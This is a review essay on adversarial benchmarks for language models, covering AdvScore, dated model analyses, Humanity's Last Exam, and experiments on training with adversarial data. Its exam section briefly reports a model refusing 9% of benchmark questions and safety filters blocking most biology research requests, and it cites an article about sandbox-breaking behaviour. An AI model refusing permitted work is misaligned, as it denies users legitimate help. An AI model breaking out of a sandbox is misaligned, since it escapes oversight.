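A low score on a test that people also fail is poor evidence of a weakness in models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, AdvScore, that is high when skilled people can answer a question and skilled models cannot.

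AdvScore relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from everyone's answers. The probability of a correct answer is

p(correct) = σ(γ × (skill − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The number γ describes how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If γ is near 0, everyone has about a 50% chance, as might happen with an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?" (Atlanta or Tbilisi).

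Sung and colleagues take the people and the models with above-average skill in their own groups, and average the skill within each. The margin μ is the probability that the skilled people answer correctly minus the probability for the skilled models. Each question then gets the score

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here δ measures how much the chances of success vary among the most skilled people, and is meant to penalise ambiguous questions. The bonus κ rewards questions that separate test-takers well. The paper's definition reduces to 1 − e^(−γ), so κ lies between 0 and 1. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores.

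| Dataset | Kind of question | Margin μ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | trivia, written against live models | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | trivia, written against live models | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | true or false claims | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | two-step factual questions | −0.12 | −0.21 |

A negative score means the models did better than the people. These scores include models up to 2024, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores year by year, adding newer models each time. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply, while FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvScore can therefore help identify datasets that are no longer harder for models than for people.

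Human scores depend heavily on who answers the questions. Online workers answered Bamboogle, and Sung and colleagues show one human response to a question about who directed the highest-grossing film: "No idea". Eight teams of trivia experts also answered questions for AdvQA, the dataset that Sung and colleagues built. Some of the difference in scores between the two datasets may come from who answered rather than from the questions.

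The penalty for ambiguity also does not work as intended. When a question's γ is near 0, the formula gives every expert a probability near 50%, so these probabilities hardly vary and δ is close to 0. Such questions still get low scores, but only because the margin between people and models also disappears. The main obstacle to wider use is the cost of collecting answers from many people, including experts, for every dataset.

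### Old failures cited as current ones

Readers can also misjudge a low score by applying it to newer models than the one tested. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a leading conference on language processing. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later in 2021.

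Some delay is reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers often choose an older model to reproduce earlier results. But a reader surveying the literature will compare the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of much older ones, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real. Citations make this worse. For example, a 2020 paper cited Jia and Liang's 2017 results on SQuAD to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

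Newer models can score much higher than older ones. On SuperGLUE's Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa's design and software are so similar to BERT's that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on both. Bowman considers the papers that studied only BERT a missed opportunity.

However, a failure found in older models may persist in newer ones, and only a new test can show whether it does. GPT-4 avoided the lexical overlap errors that BERT made on HANS, but several models from 2026 still often give the same answer to a question with and without "not".

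Bowman thinks that understating what models can do causes practical problems. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and it may also ignore their warnings about bias. He also argues that governments and researchers cannot prepare for more capable systems, whose effects could be catastrophic, without knowing accurately what current systems can do.

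He proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should state three things:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is much less capable than the best current models;
3. whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it.

For ANLI, this would give a sentence such as "BERT, a 2018 model far weaker than today's best, scored 0.0% on a test made up of pairs it had got wrong." Bowman does not propose a matching rule for successes, because developers usually make sure that a new model keeps the old one's abilities but try to remove its failures.

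### Humanity's Last Exam

The same questions apply to a much newer test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. To answer one, a model must give the number of paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. For another, it must identify the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm, according to the latest research on its medieval pronunciation. A $500,000 prize fund encouraged people to contribute.

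Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question required a written answer, every model had to get it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and experts reviewed the roughly 13,000 questions that passed.

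OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam in the paper, at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". Scores are still above zero because a model does not always give the same answer, so it can correctly answer a question it got wrong during screening. For the same reason, the researchers warn against reading much into small differences near zero.

Four of the eight models tested were not used in the screening. The scores below are for questions without images, which all eight could attempt.

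| Model | Used for screening | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | no | 13.4% |

Being left out of the screening may have helped o3-mini, but the other three excluded models did about as badly as the models used for it. The questions were hard for early-2025 models in general, whereas model C could mostly avoid model A's mistakes. Screening with several models from different companies probably helped select such broadly difficult questions.

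The screening also affects how overconfident the models appear. Phan and colleagues had each model state its confidence in its answers and compared this with its accuracy. The gap was typically between 73 and 89 percentage points, which they interpret as a sign that models make things up. But if model A stated 95% confidence in every answer and was right 95% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated and still show a gap of 95 points on the 500 questions it got wrong. The four models not used in the screening also had gaps of between 73 and 87 points, so some of the overconfidence was probably real.

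Scores have since risen sharply. A summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The newer models were not used to choose the questions, but the table suggests that this explains a few points of the rise at most. Most of the rise must have other causes, most likely greater ability.

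The 8.0% and 74.2% scores are still not exactly comparable. The models in the 2025 paper had no tools, and a model that can search the web might find the exam's answers online. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and counted any answer taken from such a source as wrong.

Safety filters also make the scores harder to interpret. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in a test by Artificial Analysis and still scored 53%, the highest result at that time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that filters in Fable 5.2 block most biology research requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 5, so a score for the public version could include some of Opus 5's answers.

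Finally, some of the official answers are in doubt, since a search for questions that models get wrong also collects questions with wrong answer keys. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed the screening, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to the experts. Reviewers should have caught many of them, and Phan and colleagues removed more after publication. Even so, they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Some of those answers may well be right. But a model that disagreed with the official answer to every disputed question could score at most about 85%, only 10 points above Claude Fable 5.2's score.

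## Whether training on failures repairs the model

Developers can add confirmed failures to a model's training data as labelled examples. The model may then lose the weakness, or it may only learn to handle examples similar to the added ones. Developers have to test it on other data to find out which happened.

### Adversarial NLI as training data

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a sample of SNLI and MNLI, plus either more pairs from those datasets or the same number of adversarial pairs from ANLI. They scored the resulting models on ANLI's development sets, on SNLI, and on the genres that appear in MNLI's training data.

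| Added to the sample | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI pairs | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| ANLI pairs | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 |

Training on the ANLI pairs raised the adversarial scores by 15 to 27 points without substantially lowering the other scores. The gain in round 1 is the most convincing. In rounds 2 and 3, a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses did about as well on the test pairs, so clues in the hypotheses could account for most of the gain in those rounds.

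BERT's results suggest that training on one round did little to improve performance on later rounds. Training on round 1 raised its score on that round from 0.0 to 44.2, though some of that rise would have come from any retraining, because the round 1 test was built from the errors of one BERT model. The same training raised its score by only 3.7 points on round 2 and 0.5 points on round 3. With round 2 added to the training data, it scored 33.4 on round 3, which is what guessing would get.

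Nie and colleagues also used an older set of NLI stress tests. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on number problems and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. Accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.2% on negation and fell from 67.9% to 67.4% on word overlap, which doesn't support their claim that ANLI was also particularly useful for both. The training helped most on number problems, which ANLI's writers had used often.

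### Adding pairs like those in HANS

HANS tests whether a model answers "entailment" because two sentences share words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from the 30 HANS templates, without repeating any HANS pair, and added them to MNLI, which increased the training data by about 8%. BERT and two of the three older networks then did very well on HANS. The third, which has no information about word order, did not.

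BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall (84.1% before, 84.4% after). Two of the older networks lost accuracy, one falling from 72.4% to 66.0% and the other from 67.0% to 63.9%.

A model could get these HANS scores by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the training data and tested BERT on those. It did well on sentences that begin with an adverb, where "Certainly the lawyer resigned" entails that the lawyer resigned and "Probably the lawyer resigned" does not. But it got 0% on passives where the premise entails the hypothesis, as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer". The training data still contained passives with the opposite label, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

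The training also helped on a separate set of comparisons, in which "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" does not entail the same sentence with the animals swapped. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. BERT improved dramatically on short comparisons and modestly on long ones. McCoy and colleagues think the gap exists because most HANS sentences are short.

### A randomised study of question writing

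Neither experiment shows how adversarial data affects a model on a wide range of unrelated tests. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied this with a randomised trial in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. The trial took seven months, cost about $50,000 and involved 984 online workers, 741 of them as writers.

The researchers assigned the writers at random to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. For each passage, a writer wrote five questions, marked the answers in the text and received $0.75. In the first two groups, each question that fooled the model earned another $0.15, so a writer could double the pay. The model counted as fooled if the F1 of its answer was below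 40%.

To compare the data fairly, Kaushik and colleagues built training sets of equal size. If three of the five questions that one group wrote about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those three, the second included three chosen at random from the same five, and the third included three chosen at random from those written by the group that had no model. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They did the same for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

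The models were tested on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 other reading comprehension datasets. For the training sets based on BERT, the table averages the published percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Model and test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, three adversarial sets | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
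| RoBERTa, three adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| ELECTRA, three adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| BERT, 12 other datasets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, 12 other datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA, 12 other datasets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on adversarial questions usually helped models answer other adversarial questions, and it helped RoBERTa the most. On the 12 other datasets, however, every model had its best average score when trained on ordinary questions.

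The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because those groups differ only in whether the writers were trying to fool a model. Having writers try to fool BERT lowered scores on the 12 datasets by 1 to 3 points. Keeping only the questions that fooled it lowered scores by another 5 to 7 points, so most of the harm came from that selection.

Wrong labels may explain part of this, since mislabelled questions should be more common among the successes. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions. The researchers discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were bad, but this would have left many mistakes.

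The writers' choice of questions probably matters too. Each set had 1,130 development questions. Of these, 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial set, and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. "Who" questions also became rarer, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 587. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so writers asked about them less, and a model trained on their questions saw fewer of these common types. Bowman and Dahl had the same worry about adversarial test sets.

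The main exception among the 12 datasets was DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on the random sample of adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on the ordinary ones. DROP's questions were also collected adversarially, and the writers trying to fool BERT asked more questions that involved numbers.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested adding adversarial questions to existing data, as developers would normally do, instead of training on them alone. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets when trained only on the original set of about 23,100 questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 42.2%, while adding the random adversarial questions raised it to 47.0% and adding the ordinary ones raised it to 47.7%. BERT started much lower, at about 20%, and improved with all three additions, also most with the ordinary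 questions.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The randomised study collected only one round of data, but the case for adversarial collection rests on repeated rounds, in which the model improves and the writers have to find new weaknesses. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds, which was feasible because it used only ten passages.

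The task was natural language inference (NLI) with two labels, entailed or not entailed. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. Other workers labelled each hypothesis, and it stayed in the data only if three out of three or four out of five of them agreed. This left each group with about 7,000 to 7,700 examples, or roughly 700 per passage.

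For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same passages without using a model, and 979 remained after ambiguous ones were removed. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its benefit then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained against the changing target scored higher, at 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% for that model.

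The advantage was smaller for another model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% accuracy with the data from the changing target and 83.1% with the ordinary data, a 16% reduction in errors. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

Wallace and colleagues found that the adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and contained fewer annotation artifacts. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on the data from the changing target and 75.4% on the ordinary data.

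This study and the randomised one are compatible. In both, training on adversarial data gave worse results at first, and Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round. The tests also measured different things. Kaushik and colleagues used datasets from other sources, while Wallace and colleagues asked new questions about passages the model had trained on. When Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on HANS and on MNLI's unfamiliar genres, all three and the model they started from performed about equally well. So 20 rounds taught the model more about ten passages, but there is no sign that it became better at inference in general.

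The later study's remaining differences also favoured adversarial data. Its workers checked every label, and its training sets included examples that had not fooled the model. The researchers also based their test loosely on the types of inference found in ANLI, so the test may resemble adversarial data more than ordinary text does.

### Why repeated rounds can stop helping

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses repeated rounds mathematically. It assumes that training always produces a model whose error rate on its training data is at most ε. It also assumes that the writers then find all of that model's errors on the examples that matter, which no real writers could do. The next training set combines the starting data and each earlier model's errors in equal parts. The final answer is the majority vote of the models.

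In the simplest case, the starting data match the examples that matter, and three rounds work as follows.

1. The first model is wrong on at most ε of the examples.
2. Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's errors. Its error rate over both halves is at most ε, so it gets at most 2ε of those errors wrong. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the examples.
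3. The errors of the first and second models each make up a third of the third model's training data, so it repeats at most 3ε of either. The second model is wrong on at most 2ε of all examples. The third model therefore shares at most 3ε² with the first and 6ε² with the second.

The majority is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of the examples. This is 2.75% if ε is 5% and 0.11% if ε is 1%.

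The main negative result of Shirali and colleagues is that more rounds cannot guarantee an error much smaller than this. For any number of rounds, they construct a case in which the majority is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of the examples. This happens because new models can forget what earlier rounds taught. After t rounds, each earlier model's errors make up only 1/(t + 1) of the training data, so a new model can get up to (t + 1) × ε of them wrong. If ε is 5%, it could get all of one earlier model's errors wrong after 19 rounds.

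The theorem does not prove that three rounds are enough. At an ε of 5%, the limit of ε²/8 is about 0.03%, far below the 2.75% that three rounds guarantee in the calculation above. Later rounds could therefore help a great deal in practice, as they did for Wallace and colleagues. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on SNLI and on a set of images, using only examples that one model had already learned to label correctly. The error of the majority vote levelled off above zero, and runs that had started badly did not recover with extra rounds.

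Wrong or arbitrary labels make things worse because no model can learn them, so they appear among the errors every time. Suppose there are two possible labels, 5% of examples are labeled at random, and a model gets at most another 1% of examples wrong. The model will disagree with half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all examples. Random labels then account for at least 71% of its apparent errors (2.5 out of 3.5), and the next model trains on these errors.

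A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier majority votes to the starting data, and then takes a vote among the three results. In theory, this reduces the guaranteed error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of collecting data and training models.

### Edited pairs and deliberately biased models

Researchers can also have people make a small edit to a training example that changes its label, instead of asking them to fool a model. The words that stay the same then occur with both labels, so they are less useful as clues. Kaushik and colleagues cite two of their own earlier studies, from 2020 and 2021, in which models trained on such edits did better on data from other sources. For NLI, however, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that a model trained on SNLI data with edited pairs generalised no better than one trained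 on a similar amount of unedited SNLI data.

Another method keeps the data and changes the training. The developer first trains a deliberately biased model, such as one that sees only the hypothesis. During the main model's training, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, which gives the method its name, product of experts:

p(label) = p_main(label) × p_biased(label) / Z

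Z is the sum of the products over all labels, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts only the main model, to raise the combined probability of the correct label. After training, the developer discards the biased model.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody". The biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and each other label 0.05, while the main model still gives every label one third. If contradiction is correct, its combined probability is already 0.9, so the pair changes the main model little. If entailment is correct, its combined probability is only 0.05, so the pair changes the main model much more. Training therefore pushes the main model less toward associating "nobody" with contradiction.

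Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used a simpler version with ELECTRA-Small on SNLI. It does not multiply probabilities. Each training pair gets a weight that falls as the biased model's confidence c rises:

weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + a tiny constant)

Accuracy barely changed, falling from 89.3% to 89.1%. The main model gave the same label as the hypothesis-only model in 45.0% of cases, down from 49.85%. Mathew takes this drop as a sign that the main model relied less on artifacts.

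That is plausible, but the paper is weak evidence for it. It gives the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The first figure conflicts with the paper's other figures, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must give the same label in at least 46.8% of cases. The second is far below the 61.6% that Román Jaimes got from the same network without premises, so the hypothesis-only model may have missed many of the clues. On 150 test pairs with negation and shared words, accuracy was 82.7% with the new training and 78.9% without it, a difference of about six pairs. Mathew also reports gains of 1.6% to 3.3% on sets of sentences constructed to test particular skills, but doesn't give either model's scores.

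### Letting a program choose the failures

The randomised study suggests that choosing which failures to train on matters as much as finding them. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Learning What to Fail On*. The language model Llama 4 Scout writes new hypotheses for existing premises. The program keeps a hypothesis if the smaller version of RoBERTa gets it wrong and three other language models all agree with the intended label. It then sorts these failures into groups of similar examples, and a small network chooses which groups to add to the training data.

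After each round of training, this network receives a reward equal to the gain on a set of difficult examples, minus penalties for accuracy lost on ordinary examples and for the amount of data used. It gradually learns which kinds of failure are worth training on.

| Failures added to the training data | SNLI | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| Random groups | 89.7 | 76.5 | 66.2 |
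| Groups the model found hardest | 91.0 | 78.5 | 69.7 |
| Groups chosen by the trained network | 92.6 | 81.0 | 72.0 |

Learned selection beat random selection by 3 to 6 points. Training only on failures also beat training on a mix that included examples RoBERTa already got right, which reached only 89.2% on SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues found the opposite. Better label checking may explain the difference, since three models had to approve every label. Without those checks, accuracy on SNLI was 91.7%.

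The starting scores are hard to accept, though. Kazoom and colleagues report that a small RoBERTa trained only on SNLI scores 75.0% on ANLI, while Nie and colleagues' larger RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 31.1%. Kazoom and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 17-point gain on MNLI is also unusual, because the four other models they tried started between 61.9% and 68.1% and gained about 5 points each. The comparison between ways of choosing failures is more useful than the scores, but it all comes from one paper.

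### Better pretraining

Changing the pretrained model can matter more than changing the training data. When trained on the same 23,100 original questions and no adversarial data, BERT averaged about 20% on Kaushik and colleagues' 12 datasets, ELECTRA 29% and RoBERTa 47%. None of the questions they added to the training data brought BERT above 36%. They note that earlier researchers attributed RoBERTa's advantage on unfamiliar data to its larger and more varied pretraining text.

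Pretraining seems to help partly by letting a model generalise from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) attributes pretrained models' better results on challenge sets to this, and reports that pretraining helped little where such examples were very scarce. MNLI has only 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and the 2019 BERT model learned little from them. The 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues added were enough, but they did not test whether fewer would have worked.
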